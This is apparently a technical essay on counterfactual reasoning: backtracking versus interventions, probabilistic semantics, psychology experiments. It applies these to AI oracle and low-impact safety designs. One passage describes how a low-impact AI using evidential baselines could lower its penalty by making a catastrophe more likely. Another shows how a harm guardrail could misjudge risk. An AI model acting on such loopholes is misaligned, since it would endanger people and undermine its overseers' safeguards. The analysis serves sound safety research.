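A related approach replaces the weights on interventions with chances, which are objective probabilities rather than degrees of belief. In Leitgeb (2012), *A Probabilistic Semantics for Counterfactuals. Part A*, "If A were the case, B would be the case" is true if the chance of B given A is very high. "If the match were struck, it would light" can then be true even if struck matches occasionally fail to light. A stricter version, which Schwarz examines and attributes to Alan Hájek, requires the chance of the consequent, measured at the fork, to be exactly 1. Both versions are close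 to the rules above. Leitgeb's mixes the routes and sets a threshold, while the strict version requires the consequent to hold on every route that had some chance of happening.

Hájek, in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, argues for using chances by showing that the most similar world is often an improbable one. Suppose you arrive a minute early for an appointment after a long journey. A similarity account implies that you would still have been on time if you had got lost, because in the most similar world where you get lost, you go astray for only a few seconds. But if the journey had one turning that was easy to miss, and missing it costs half an hour, the likeliest way of getting lost would have made you late. Hájek objects to any theory that ranks worlds, whether by similarity or anything else, and considers only the top of the ranking, because it ignores outcomes that had a real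 chance. The same objection applies to considering only the likeliest way for the antecedent to come about. If a coin that nobody tossed is slightly biased towards heads, that rule implies that it would have landed heads if it had been tossed.

Mixing the routes has trouble with another of Hájek's examples, "If we were in Rome or Baghdad, we would be in Italy." Nearly everyone he asked called this false, though most of them would presumably be much likelier to visit Rome than Baghdad. Most of them also rejected a version without "or", so that word doesn't explain the verdict. In that version, if we were in "a great ancient city" on a river whose name begins with "Ti", which could be Rome on the Tiber or Baghdad on the Tigris, we would be in Italy. A plain "would" seems to require more than a high probability. The sentence sounds better with "probably" added, and Einstein's remark contained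 that word.

The strict version of the chance theory gets the Rome example right, since there is some chance of being in Baghdad. Schwarz looks for cases where there is no such chance. You bet that I will draw a red ball from an urn, and I draw a green one. Someone says that you would have won if I had drawn a red or a yellow ball. This seems to imply, falsely, that you would have won if I had drawn a yellow ball, and it still seems to imply this after we have both looked into the urn and seen that it contains no yellow balls. But then there was no chance of drawing yellow, so the chance of red, given red or yellow, was 1. The chance theory therefore makes the sentence true and gives no reason to consider yellow balls.

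The impression can also disappear. Suppose I first point out that if I had drawn a red or a yellow ball, it would have been red. This sounds fine, and it makes the claim about your winning sound better too, although the chances have not changed. Conditionals with "might" are another difficulty. "If it had rained or snowed, the match might have been cancelled" suggests that either kind of weather might have led to a cancellation, but on the chance theory it is enough that rain might have.

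Schwarz concludes that the problem lies in conversation, not in the meaning of counterfactuals. A speaker who knew only that rain would have stopped the match could have said so more briefly, so adding "or snowed" suggests that snow would have stopped it too. Similarly, people take "You may have tea or coffee" as permission for either. This also explains why "If Spain had joined the war, Hitler would have been pleased" sounds better than "If Spain had joined the war on the side of the Allies or the ...", although Spain had no other side to join. Because the longer sentence mentions the Allies, listeners expect it to claim that Hitler would have been pleased if Spain had joined them.

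This weakens the case for requiring the consequent to hold on every route, because people may reject a true sentence for what it suggests. It does not show that mixing by probability is correct. Schwarz's explanation starts from the similarity theory, and his objection about the runs in the morning and afternoon counts against any theory that lets the fork move with the antecedent.

### "Would" and "would have to"

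So far, the rules have dealt with how the antecedent comes about. Cumming and Winans (2021), in *Counterfactuals and Abduction*, ask what a speaker may then infer from it. By "abduction" they mean an inference from something to its cause or explanation, which is different from choosing a probable route to an antecedent. In one of their examples, a lawn is wet because it rained. The only other thing that could have wetted it is a sprinkler, which runs on a timer and was off. Compare:

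- If it hadn't rained, the sprinkler would have been on.
- If it hadn't rained, the sprinkler would have to have been on.

The sentence with "would have been" sounds false or odd, while the one with "would have to have been" sounds true. Cumming and Winans conclude that "would", unlike "would have to", does not allow a consequent that explains the antecedent or one of the facts the speaker is relying on, such as the wet grass. Lewis had noticed that "would have to" goes with backtracking, but Cumming and Winans trace the difference to the verb and not to counterfactual thinking. "Will" has the same restriction as "would", even in sentences that are not counterfactual. Someone who smells smoke can say "The neighbours must be barbecuing" but not "The neighbours will be barbecuing." "Will be" is fine if the neighbours barbecue every Friday and the speaker has just remembered that it is Friday.

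If they are right, the two Oswald sentences are weaker evidence for two kinds of conditional reasoning than most philosophers have assumed. "Someone else did" is an inference from Kennedy's death to its cause, and "would" simply rules out such inferences.

Cumming and Winans also argue that interventions rule out too much. A firework fails to go off, and someone says, "If there had been a flash, there would have been a bang." This is true, because a flash would have come from an explosion, which would also have made a bang. Backtracking to the likeliest cause gives the right answer, because it goes back from the flash to the explosion and then forward to the bang. An intervention that sets the flash to "yes" cuts it off from the explosion, so the firework still has not exploded and there is no bang. Lassiter's rule gives the same wrong answer, since "there was a flash" leaves only one intervention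 to choose.

A speaker can therefore use "would" when reasoning back to a cause and then forward to another of its effects, but not when the conclusion is the cause itself. An oracle that reasons from an unread forecast to a fire, and from the fire to a fall in investment, takes the same two steps as someone who reasons from the flash to the bang, so English grammar doesn't rule out its inference. But a defender of interventions could accept this account of English and still prefer interventions for forecasting, where the aim is to find out what a change would do.

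The ban on inferring causes has an awkward exception. In an example from the linguist Angelika Kratzer, the King of Bavaria is at home whenever the flag is up and the lights are on at his castle. Today the lights are on but the flag is down, and the king is away. "If the flag had been up, the king would have been home" sounds true, even though his being at home causes the flag to go up. Cumming and Winans answer that the flag is a signal, so listeners get the king's presence from the flag's message rather than by inferring its cause. They support this with a variant in which all we know is that the steward is the only person allowed to raise the flag. In that case, "If the flag had been up, the steward would have been home" sounds wrong. The distinction is plausible, but the rule then needs a separate clause for signals.

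### Why everyday antecedents lead to ordinary worlds

For most everyday antecedents, the differences among these rules hardly matter. A single common mishap is usually enough to make the antecedent true, while more elaborate routes need several mishaps at once, and their small probabilities multiply. If two rifles each jam once in a hundred times, one jam is 198 times as probable as two. If someone asks what would have happened if the 8.15 train had not run, a signal fault or a sick driver gets nearly all the probability, and a war gets almost none. Using only the likeliest route then gives nearly the same answer as mixing all the routes. The rule that requires the consequent on every route also agrees if people leave out the routes they consider unrealistic. The likeliest cause also tends to be local. For example, a sick driver stops the train but does not otherwise affect how full the bus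 is.

The weights are relative, however. Lassiter points out that a far-fetched route can still get a high weight if the alternatives are even less plausible. Before we can use probability to choose between routes, we have to decide which facts to keep, and so how far back the routes may begin. If we keep the German army's actual position on the morning of 15 August 1941, the quantum jump to Moscow gets all the weight, because nothing else could have brought the army there in time. If we drop that fact, an advance by road becomes possible and gets most of the weight.

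The other danger is an antecedent that requires many separate things to go wrong at once. Suppose someone at the concert had said "If nobody had shown up" instead of "If not all of these people had shown up". Lassiter's rule would remove all the fans, since there is only one way for nobody to be there. With a rule that selects the most likely cause, their absence needs an explanation. If each of the 90,000 fans had a 10% chance of staying at home, the probability that all of them did so independently is 1 in 10^90,000. Even if the chance that a bomb threat had emptied the stadium was only one in a million, the bomb threat would get almost all the weight.

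## Backtracking inside a causal model

Lassiter's rule uses probable causes to choose between interventions but leaves those causes unchanged, whereas full backtracking changes them. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives the first general mathematical account of how to do this in a structural causal model.

An intervention replaces an equation in the model, whereas backtracking keeps every equation and changes the values of the background variables. Here u denotes the actual values of these variables and u* denotes their counterfactual values.

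To choose among the many counterfactual backgrounds u* that would make the antecedent true, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a backtracking conditional, P_B(u* | u). It assigns a probability to every u* given the actual background u, before any antecedent is specified. The modeler has to supply this conditional.

### A worked example

Their example has three variables:

X = U_X
Y = X + U_Y
Z = X + Y + U_Z

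The background variables are independent, and each has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and we ask what X and Z would have been if Y had been 3. The only background values that fit the observations are U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1.

An intervention replaces the equation for Y with Y = 3 and keeps that background. X is still 1, and Z is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3.

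Backtracking keeps the equation for Y, so U_X* and U_Y* must add up to 3. Infinitely many pairs do. Three of them, with U_Z left at −1, are:

| What changes | U_X* | U_Y* | X* | Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Only U_X | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Both, equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Changing only U_Y gives the same answer as the intervention. Changing U_X raises X as well, and since X also feeds directly into Z, Z comes out higher.

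Now suppose the backtracking conditional draws each counterfactual value from a normal distribution around the actual one, with variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z². A variable with a small variance seldom moves far. The calculation then has three steps:

1. **Cross-world abduction.** Multiply P(u) by P_B(u* | u) to get a joint distribution over pairs of actual and counterfactual backgrounds. Keep only the pairs in which u produces the observations and u* produces the antecedent, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1. Here u must be (1, 1, −1), and U_X* + U_Y* must be 3.
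2. **Marginalisation.** Sum over the actual backgrounds, which leaves a distribution over u* alone. In this example only one actual background remains, so there is nothing to add up. Writing r for σ_X²/σ_Y², the mean of U_X* is 1 + r/(1 + r).
3. **Prediction.** Put the remaining u* through the unchanged equations. The mean of X* is 1 + r/(1 + r), and the mean of Z* is 3 + r/(1 + r).

If the variances of U_X and U_Y are equal, r is 1 and the means are 1.5 and 3.5. If U_X barely varies, r is close to 0 and the result is close to the intervention's. If U_Y barely varies, r is very large and the means approach 2 and 4. The equations and observations are the same in every case, so only the backtracking conditional determines where between 3 and 4 the mean of Z falls.

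Backtracking also can't distinguish which of two variables causes the other. Suppose X and Y are always equal because a single background variable U determines both. X might cause Y, Y might cause X, or U might cause each of them separately. Changing U changes X and Y together in all three cases, so backtracking gives the same answers. An intervention on X would change Y only if X causes Y. This matters to the ministry because, if slumps and unread forecasts always went together, backtracking would predict a slump from an unread forecast whether the unread forecast had caused the slump or a war had caused both. Von Kügelgen and colleagues recommend backtracking for diagnosis and explanation, and interventions for questions about effects.

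### The production line

A simpler example comes from Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*. A factory has a stop signal S and two production lines, A and B, which stop whenever the signal comes on:

A = S
B = S

A value of 1 means the signal is on or the line has stopped. Today all three variables are 1. If line A had kept running, would line B have kept running too?

An intervention sets A to 0 and cuts it off from the signal, which is still on, so line B still stops. This is the right answer for someone who wonders what would have happened if an engineer had overridden the controls on line A. Backtracking keeps the equation A = S, so line A can run only if the signal is off, and then line B runs as well. That answer suits an investigator who wants to know what an uneventful day would have looked like.

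With these equations there is only one lawful way for line A to keep running, so we don't need the backtracking conditional to choose between histories. Some antecedents, such as "if line A had kept running while line B stopped", contradict the equations, and backtracking gives no answer. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest adding a switch to each equation, as an extra background variable. The switch is normally off, which leaves the equation unchanged, but turning it on forces that equation's variable to a fixed value. Overriding line A is then another possible change to the background, with its own probability, so we can compare how likely it is with how likely a silent signal is.

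### Small changes or probable ones

A backtracking conditional can favour backgrounds that are close to the actual one, or it can ignore the actual background and favour whatever was probable to begin with. Von Kügelgen and colleagues give a formula that combines the two:

P_B(u* | u) ∝ P(u*)^α · exp(−β · d(u*, u))

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and d is a distance between backgrounds. The number α sets the weight of prior probability, and β sets the weight of closeness. If α is 1 and β is 0, the observations have no effect, and backtracking becomes evidential conditioning on the antecedent. In the worked example, the mean of Z would then be 4.5, rather than the 3.5 given by closeness with equal variances. The mean of X is 1.5 either way, but without closeness U_Z returns to its average of 0, although we know it was actually −1.

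Prior probability and closeness can also pick out different causes. Suppose the factory's stop signal comes on one day in a hundred, and the relay that carries it to line A sticks one day in a thousand. Line B has no such fault. Today the signal came on and the relay worked. Line A could have kept running because the signal stayed off, or because the relay stuck. The prior probability of a silent signal and a working relay is 0.99 × 0.999, while that of a signal and a stuck relay is 0.01 × 0.001, so the silent signal is about 99,000 times as probable. But silencing the signal alters the whole factory's day, so we might count it as a change of size 5 and a stuck relay as a change of size 1. The answer for line B then depends on the weights:

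| Weights | Favoured cause | Odds | Line B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior only (α = 1, β = 0) | Signal off | 99,000 to 1 | Keeps running |
| Closeness only (α = 0, β = 1) | Relay stuck | 55 to 1 | Stops |
| Both (α = 1, β = 1) | Signal off | 1,800 to 1 | Keeps running |
| Both, closeness tripled (α = 1, β = 3) | Relay stuck | 1.6 to 1 | Stops |

Closeness favours the small local fault here because the antecedent concerns one line. Suppose the factory had twenty lines, each with its own relay, and we asked what would have happened if they had all kept running. Explaining this by local faults would require twenty stuck relays, which is a change of size 20 because distances add up. The silent signal is a change of size 5, so closeness would now favour it too, by about three million to one. An unread forecast is like the twenty lines if many people would each have to miss it.

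Liu and colleagues measured how much the backtracking conditional matters in two small models. They kept the equations, observations and antecedent the same and narrowed the conditional, a normal distribution around the actual background, from a variance of 1 to 0.01. In one model, the standard deviation of the counterfactual outcome fell from 2.20 to 0.42. In the other, it fell from 1.31 to 0.75 and then rose to 0.92, so staying closer to the actual background does not always make the answer more definite.

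How close to stay also depends on what the counterfactual is for. Beckers makes this point about language models in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and then draws one at random. Suppose a model has answered one prompt, and we want to know what it would have answered to another. The designers intend the draws to be random, and Beckers argues that on this reading the actual answer is no evidence about the counterfactual one, so we can find out what the model might have said just by running it on the new prompt. Read literally, though, the program is deterministic. Its draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, and we could carry the generator's state over to the new prompt as a background variable.

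Other researchers link the draws so that the counterfactual answer stays close to the actual one. Beckers accepts that this is useful for comparing several models with fewer samples. But it makes an answer harder to explain, because this kind of explanation requires finding a slight change to the prompt that would have led to a very different answer.

### When several backgrounds fit the facts

The observations in the worked example revealed the actual background exactly, but often more than one background fits the facts. If X = U² and X is 1, for example, U could be 1 or −1. Liu and colleagues handle this with optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible. Their method takes every background that fits the facts, weighted by its probability, and moves each one to the nearest background that makes the antecedent true. They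 prove that this minimizes the average squared distance moved.

One of their examples shows a side effect. The equations are:

X₁ = U₁
X₂ = X₁² + X₁U₂ + U₂²
X₃ = X₁X₂ + U₃

The observed values are 0, 1 and 1, so U₁ is 0, U₃ is 1, and U₂ is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose X₂ had been 2. Moving to the nearest background values that make this true shifts U₁ to about 0.19 if U₂ is positive and to about −0.19 if it is negative. X₃ is then either 1.37 or 0.63, with equal probability. But this makes U₁ depend on U₂, although the model treats them as independent. Liu and colleagues therefore offer a second version of the method, which requires the background variables to stay independent. It leaves U₁ at 0 and moves U₂ to √2 or −√2, so X₃ is 1 in both cases, the same value that an intervention on X₂ gives.

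With the transport method, we don't have to specify a backtracking conditional in advance. Liu and colleagues prove that for any observation and antecedent, some backtracking conditional would give the same answer. But that conditional may differ from question to question, and somebody still has to choose the distance, which in the factory means deciding how a silent signal compares with a stuck relay.

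The experiments tested both versions on four invented systems with five to ten variables. Moving each background to its nearest suitable point always required the least change. In one six-variable system the change was 0.287, against 0.385 to 0.783 for the methods that preserved or encouraged independence. Part of this advantage arises because the solutions slightly miss the antecedent. In another system the nearest-point method scored 1.435, below the true minimum of 1.480 for satisfying the antecedent exactly.

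Their comparison with interventions is more informative. In the ten-variable system, the antecedent set one variable to a value that its equation could not have produced from its actual causes. An intervention imposes that value anyway, while backtracking can look for different causes that would have produced it. All these tests assume that we know the equations, and Liu and colleagues say that larger systems remain a problem.

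*Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) applies backtracking to images, with trained neural networks as the equations. One of its questions is what a handwritten digit would have looked like if it had been brighter. Brighter digits in the data tend to be thicker, so the counterfactual digit is thicker too. One version of the method samples from the whole distribution of counterfactual backgrounds, and a simpler version returns only the most probable background.

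### How people choose

Psychologists have tested which changes people make when they backtrack. Many of the experiments start from Eric Hiddleston's 2005 theory, which allows only worlds, called minimal networks, that obey the causal laws and differ from ours no more than necessary. Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, illustrate these with a smoke alarm that goes off if someone cooks bacon or burns toast. Today nobody did either, and the alarm was silent. Supposing that it had sounded gives two minimal networks, one with bacon and no burnt toast, and one with burnt toast and no bacon. The theory excludes a world with both, no matter how often both happen on the same morning.

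The psychologist Lance Rips turned this into a theory of probability judgements. People might count the minimal networks equally, which gives bacon a probability of 0.5, or they might weight each network by its probability. If the household cooks bacon on 90% of mornings and burns toast on 30%, the weights are 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 for bacon without burnt toast and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 for burnt toast without bacon. The probability of bacon is then 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95.

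People do not reliably keep to minimal networks. In *Backwards counterfactuals and the closest possible world*, Grosu, Le and Ganea showed adults a box that lit up when certain blocks were on it, and analysed the answers of 36 of them. They asked participants to suppose a change to a block or to the light and choose between two pictures, one of which showed more changes than necessary. Participants chose the picture with fewer changes 96.3% of the time when reasoning forwards from a block to the light, but only 56.5% of the time when reasoning backwards from the light to the blocks. On the backward questions, they still preferred the picture with fewer changes if only one of the blocks could affect the light, but did no better than chance if both could.

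For example, one box lit up only when both blocks were on it, and both were. Removing one block would have been enough to turn the light off, but when asked to imagine that the light had been off, about half the participants chose the picture with no blocks. This may be partly because either block could have been missing, and the pictures showed only one of these possibilities. Grosu and colleagues also suggest that some people may have treated the two blocks as a unit.

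Lucas and Kemp drop the requirement of minimal change. In their model, every background variable has a probability s, called its stability, of keeping its actual value. Otherwise the model draws a new value from the prior distribution:

P(U* | U) = s · δ(U) + (1 − s) · P(U*)

Here δ(U) puts all the probability on the actual value. If s is 1, the counterfactual background is the actual one, as in Pearl's account of interventions. If s is 0, what actually happened has no influence on it.

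In the smoke alarm example without the toast, the household cooks bacon on 90% of mornings, and air currents carry the smoke to the alarm 90% of the time. Today there was bacon and the alarm sounded. With s at 0.5, the bacon and the air currents each have a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95 of staying as they were. If we suppose that the alarm was silent, either there was no bacon (0.05), or there was bacon but the smoke missed the alarm (0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475). The probability of bacon is then 0.0475/0.0975, or about 0.49. If we suppose instead that someone disabled the alarm, that explains the silence, and the probability of bacon stays at 0.95.

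Lucas and Kemp tested the model in six experiments about hormones in mice. They recruited 111 people for the counterfactual questions and kept the 64 who answered every check question correctly. In the simplest experiment, a mouse had two unrelated hormones, A and B, each found in only about 10% of mice. Participants judged how likely the mouse would be to still have B if it had lacked A. They gave an average probability of 0.53 when they imagined observing that A was absent, and 0.72 when they imagined a special feed that prevented A. In a separate group, who had not heard that this mouse had both hormones, the averages were 0.41 and 0.46. People therefore gave some weight to the facts about the mouse, but they did not simply assume that B would stay the same. The model predicts about 0.58 for both counterfactuals, so it does not explain why the imagined feed made people more confident about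 B.

Two other experiments challenged minimal networks. In one, hormones A and B were both very common, and either was enough to produce hormone C. The mouse in question had none of the three. Minimal networks imply that if it had had C, it would have had only one of A and B, so the probability of each would be 0.5. Participants thought A and B were each more likely than not. In the other experiment, A always produced C and B almost always did, and the mouse had all three. If C had been absent, A must have been absent too, but B could have been present and failed to produce C. Minimal networks therefore imply that B would still have been present. Participants were much less sure of this, presumably because B so rarely fails.

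Over all six experiments, the correlation between the model's predictions and the average judgements was 0.95, with s at 0.53. It was 0.70 for minimal networks and 0.21 for Pearl's model, which never backtracks. The advantage over minimal networks nearly disappeared on data from four earlier experiments by Rips, where the correlations were 0.86 and 0.85. Lucas and Kemp had designed some of their experiments to separate the theories, so the older data may not have distinguished them.

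Averages can also hide large differences between people. Rehder, Zheng and colleagues, in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, asked 47 New York students for 56 judgements each about four hormones. Hormone A usually caused B, and either B or C could cause D. The students first answered ordinary questions, such as how likely a mouse without B was to have A. They then learned which hormones five particular mice had and answered counterfactual questions about them. They also judged how far one hormone was responsible for another.

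The researchers compared Lucas and Kemp's model with a baseline that ignored the actual facts and with two new models based on sampling. The better of these, the Exogenous Sampler, starts from the actual background and changes it at random for a limited number of steps. After a short run the result is still close to the facts, but after a long one it no longer depends on them and follows the prior distribution. The Exogenous Sampler did almost exactly as well as Lucas and Kemp's model, with an average correlation for individual students of 0.675 against 0.676. The baseline averaged 0.566 but was still the best model for about a fifth of the students.

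The median stability was 0.26, about half of what Lucas and Kemp had found. A few students were above 0.75 and some were close to 0, so people who heard the same story disagreed about how much of it to keep. Even the best models failed to predict one pattern in the answers. When a question removed hormone C from a mouse that had no B, the models predicted some chance that B would now be present. The students seemed to assume that B would still be absent, as if they kept facts fixed when the antecedent had no bearing on them. Rehder and colleagues found that the models' predictions had a correlation of about 0.95 with the average counterfactual judgements but only 0.64 with individuals' judgements.

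In these experiments, participants knew what had happened before they imagined something else. The ministry asks its question before anyone can read the answer, so many of the relevant background values are still unknown. Keeping an unknown value gives the same distribution as drawing a new one, namely the prior. If the oracle uses Lucas and Kemp's rule and treats "nobody reads the answer" as an observation, stability can preserve what the oracle already knows, for example that the country is at peace on 1 March. Stability doesn't change the chance of a fire that nobody knows about yet, and for such events the oracle gives the same answer as under evidential conditioning.

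## How the likeliest cause spoils an oracle's prediction

An oracle that conditions on an unread forecast has to average over everything that might have kept people from reading it. Write F for the June index and E[F | c] for its expected value if nobody reads the forecast in circumstances c. Then

E[F | unread] = Σ_c P(c | unread) · E[F | c].

Each weight comes from Bayes' rule:

P(c | unread) = P(unread | c) · P(c) / P(unread).

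A cause's weight depends on how common it is and how reliably it keeps everyone from reading the forecast. Officials often go on holiday, but somebody else nearly always opens the forecast. Hardly anyone looks at an investment forecast on the day a war breaks out, though wars are rare.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's formula is narrower than their description of it. Their oracle gets its highest reward by reporting E(F | E), where E is an erasure, a random event built into the set-up that hides the answer from everyone. They describe this number as the expected value of F "given that its output is never read". The description fits the formula only if nothing except an erasure can keep people from reading the output. A fire or a war could also do that, so conditioning on "never read" makes both more likely, while conditioning on the erasure leaves their probabilities unchanged.

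### What a cause must do to contaminate a forecast

An intervention leaves all circumstances with their original probabilities, P(c). Subtracting its forecast from the conditioned one gives the contamination, which is the part of the prediction due to the inferred cause:

contamination = Σ_c [P(c | unread) − P(c)] · E[F | c].

Substituting Bayes' rule turns this into a covariance:

contamination = Cov(P(unread | C), E[F | C]) / P(unread).

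A covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together, in this case the chance that nobody reads the forecast in given circumstances and the level of the index in those circumstances. A cause distorts the forecast only if it affects both. A forgetful deputy explains why nobody read the forecast but has no effect on investment. A rise in interest rates lowers investment but doesn't stop people from reading the forecast, so an unread forecast gives the oracle no reason to expect higher rates. A war distorts the forecast because it both keeps people from reading it and closes factories.

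The covariance can also be positive. If officials open the forecast only when they are worried about the economy, an unread forecast suggests the economy is doing well, and the oracle's prediction will be too high. Because the formula divides by P(unread), even a small covariance can badly distort a forecast that people almost always read.

### An invented example

Suppose somebody reads the ministry's forecast on all but five occasions in 100,000. The causes and figures below are invented.

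| Why nobody read it | Chance per question | Share of unread cases | June index | Points off the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone forgot | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 100 | 0 |
| Fire at the ministry | 2 in 100,000 | 40% | 95 | 2 |
| Sabotage | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 80 | 4 |
| Wide catastrophe | 1 in 100,000 | 20% | 20 | 16 |

The fire lowers the index slightly because the ministry pays grants to firms that buy machinery, and the payments stop for a few weeks. The saboteurs attack the banks' payment system as well as the oracle. The catastrophe might be a war or a severe epidemic. An oracle that mixes the causes by their probability reports

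0.2 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 + 0.2 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 78.

An intervention gives 99.999, because the disasters keep their original tiny probabilities. The contamination is about 22 points, enough to make the ministry prepare for a deep recession that there is no reason to expect.

Officials can't tell from the figure of 78 alone that 16 of the 22 missing points come from a catastrophe with a one-in-five share of the unread cases. The number looks like a forecast of a bad but ordinary slump, although none of the four causes leads to an index of 78. An oracle that uses only the likeliest cause assumes a fire and reports 95. This is closer to the 100 the ministry wanted, but only because the most common disaster in the table happens to be mild. Officials who see 95 would probably take it for a slight economic slowdown and learn nothing about the sabotage or the catastrophe. The answer also depends on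 fire's narrow lead over sabotage. If sabotage were three times as common, it would overtake fire and the forecast would drop to 80.

The oracle that reports 78 is answering correctly under its own scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke reward their oracle with a proper scoring rule, under which its best answer is the true expected value. A common example is the negative squared error. If the scoring covers every occasion when nobody reads the forecast, an answer of 78 has an average squared error of 886, compared with 1,370 for an answer of 100. Training would therefore teach the oracle to give the contaminated answer.

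Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a scoring rule for a different kind of question, where the oracle gives the most likely value and its probability. With the invented figures, it would answer "95, with a probability of 0.4". From the low probability, the ministry could at least tell that most of the unread cases turn out differently. Their design also lets people ask several questions at once and add up the scores, so the ministry could ask for the probability that its building will have burned down by June. An answer of 40% would make it obvious that something was wrong with the baseline. But officials would have to think of the right disasters to ask about, and an automatic system would have to check each answer.

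### Why an eager audience makes it worse

The forecast in the example goes unread so rarely because many people want to see it. Suppose each reader forgets to look at it one time in twenty, independently of the others, while the three disasters keep their chances from the table. When a disaster is the reason, the index averages 72.5. The forecast then depends heavily on the number of readers:

| Readers | Chance that all of them forget | Forecast if nobody reads it |
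|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 20 | 99.98 |
| 2 | 1 in 400 | 99.6 |
| 3 | 1 in 8,000 | 93.3 |
| 4 | 1 in 160,000 | 76.2 |
| 5 | 1 in 3,200,000 | 72.7 |

Each extra reader makes it twenty times less likely that everyone forgets to read the prediction, but a disaster such as a war can distract five readers as easily as one. With four readers, disasters account for 86% of the cases in which nobody reads it.

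Real readers are less independent than this. They may all get the forecast from one mail server, which can break down for a day and keep it from all of them without harming investment. A shared, harmless cause like this protects the forecast much better than any number of people forgetting separately.

But people also tend to fix harmless faults. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, consider an AI that has to leave the world roughly as it would be if nobody had managed to turn the AI on. They remark in a footnote that if it failed to start, its designers would start to doubt their probability estimates and would likely try again. Similarly, a ministry that expects a forecast at nine o'clock will call by ten to ask for it. The forecast will stay unread until June only if nobody notices the harmless fault for months. If the staff catch nine out of ten such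 lapses, the chance that everyone forgets falls from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, and the mixture in the invented example falls from 78 to 73.2.

An oracle that everyone relies on therefore gives a worse baseline than one that people often ignore. This fits AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning, in a comment on Stuart_Armstrong's *Un-manipulable counterfactuals* (2015), that conditioning on extremely improbable events can lead to strange beliefs.

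### Adding a harmless reason

The ministry could give the oracle a better explanation by adding a device that sometimes hides the forecast from everyone. A random number decides when this happens, and the device affects nothing else. Let q be the chance that it hides a given forecast, and let s be the chance that something else keeps everyone from reading, which is 5 in 100,000 in the example. The index averages 100 when the device is responsible and 78 otherwise. Ignoring the tiny chance of both happening at once, the forecast is

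E[F | unread] = (q · 100 + s · 78) / (q + s) = 100 − 22 · s / (q + s).

If the device hides one forecast in 100, the other causes make up about 0.5% of the unread cases, and the forecast is about 99.9. If it hides one in a million, the other causes make up 98% of the unread cases, and the forecast is about 78.4, so the device hardly helps.

To keep the error under 0.1, the ministry needs

22 · s / (q + s) < 0.1, so q + s > 220 · s, so q > 219 · s ≈ 0.011.

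The device must be at least 219 times as likely as all the other causes together, so it has to hide about one forecast in 91. A ministry that asks for a forecast every quarter would lose one roughly every 23 years.

An oracle that uses only the likeliest cause can work with a device that hides far fewer forecasts. Once the device hides more than 2 forecasts in 100,000, it is a likelier cause than a fire, and the answer jumps from 95 to 100. If the device hides one forecast in 10,000, the likeliest-cause rule gives 100, while the mixture gives only 92.7 because a third of the unread cases have other causes. For a ministry that wants a clean baseline, this is a reason to use the likeliest cause. But the rule doesn't show how close another cause is to overtaking the device, and nobody knows the chance of a fire or a war very precisely.

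Armstrong and Levinstein's design includes such a device. The signal that turns on their AI travels along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of interrupting it. They keep the chance tiny so that the AI will almost certainly turn on, and they point out that a conditional probability doesn't depend on how probable its condition is. This works as long as only the gas can stop the signal. If someone might also cut the wire, or the building might burn down, the chance that the gas interrupts the signal matters in the same way as q above.

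### Other designs that need a clean baseline

Contamination matters beyond economic forecasts because several safety proposals compare an AI's actions with what would happen without them. Armstrong and Levinstein give their AI the utility function

U = u − μR,

where u rewards it for its task, R is a penalty for changing the world, and μ sets the size of the penalty. One version of R compares the probabilities of a vast number of facts about the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, when the AI is on and when it is off. Suppose the AI treats its being off as evidence, and the usual explanation is a catastrophe that also closes stock exchanges. The AI would then incur a penalty for leaving the exchanges open, and it could reduce the penalty by making a catastrophe more likely. The wire and the gas give the AI a harmless reason to be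 off. Armstrong and Levinstein use ordinary conditional probability for simplicity, but they note that a version based on causal consequences might be preferable.

In Bengio and colleagues' design, a guardrail estimates how much more likely harm would be if the system released an answer than if it withheld it. The guardrail blocks the answer if the difference in log-odds (the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of harm) is above a threshold. Suppose, again with invented figures, that releasing an answer carries a 1% risk of harm and withholding it a 0.1% risk. The difference in log-odds is 2.3, so a strict threshold would block the answer. But the system mostly withholds answers when the situation looks dangerous, so a guardrail that treated withholding as evidence of danger might estimate the risk after a withheld answer at 2%. The difference would then be −0.7, and releasing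 the answer would look safer than withholding it, even though it increases the risk tenfold. The design avoids this problem because it treats both releasing and withholding an answer as interventions.

Even Heitzig, who rejects the question about an unread answer, needs to know what would happen if the oracle declined to answer. Under certain assumptions, including that a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, his oracle reports an interval between this no-information baseline and a self-confirming forecast. People would reach that forecast by publishing the baseline, replacing it with the resulting outcome, and repeating this until the number stopped changing.

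For the ministry, publishing 100 leads to an index of 103. If no forecast between 100 and 110 confirms itself, repeating the process raises the forecast to 110, and the interval runs from 100 to 110. If the oracle started from a contaminated baseline of 78, the forecast would stop rising at 90, provided that no lower forecast confirms itself. The interval would then run from 78 to 90 and exclude the true baseline. Heitzig guards against this by having the oracle treat its own report as an intervention. He adds that the distinction matters only if the predictor models the process that produces its reports.

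### Is the worry exaggerated?

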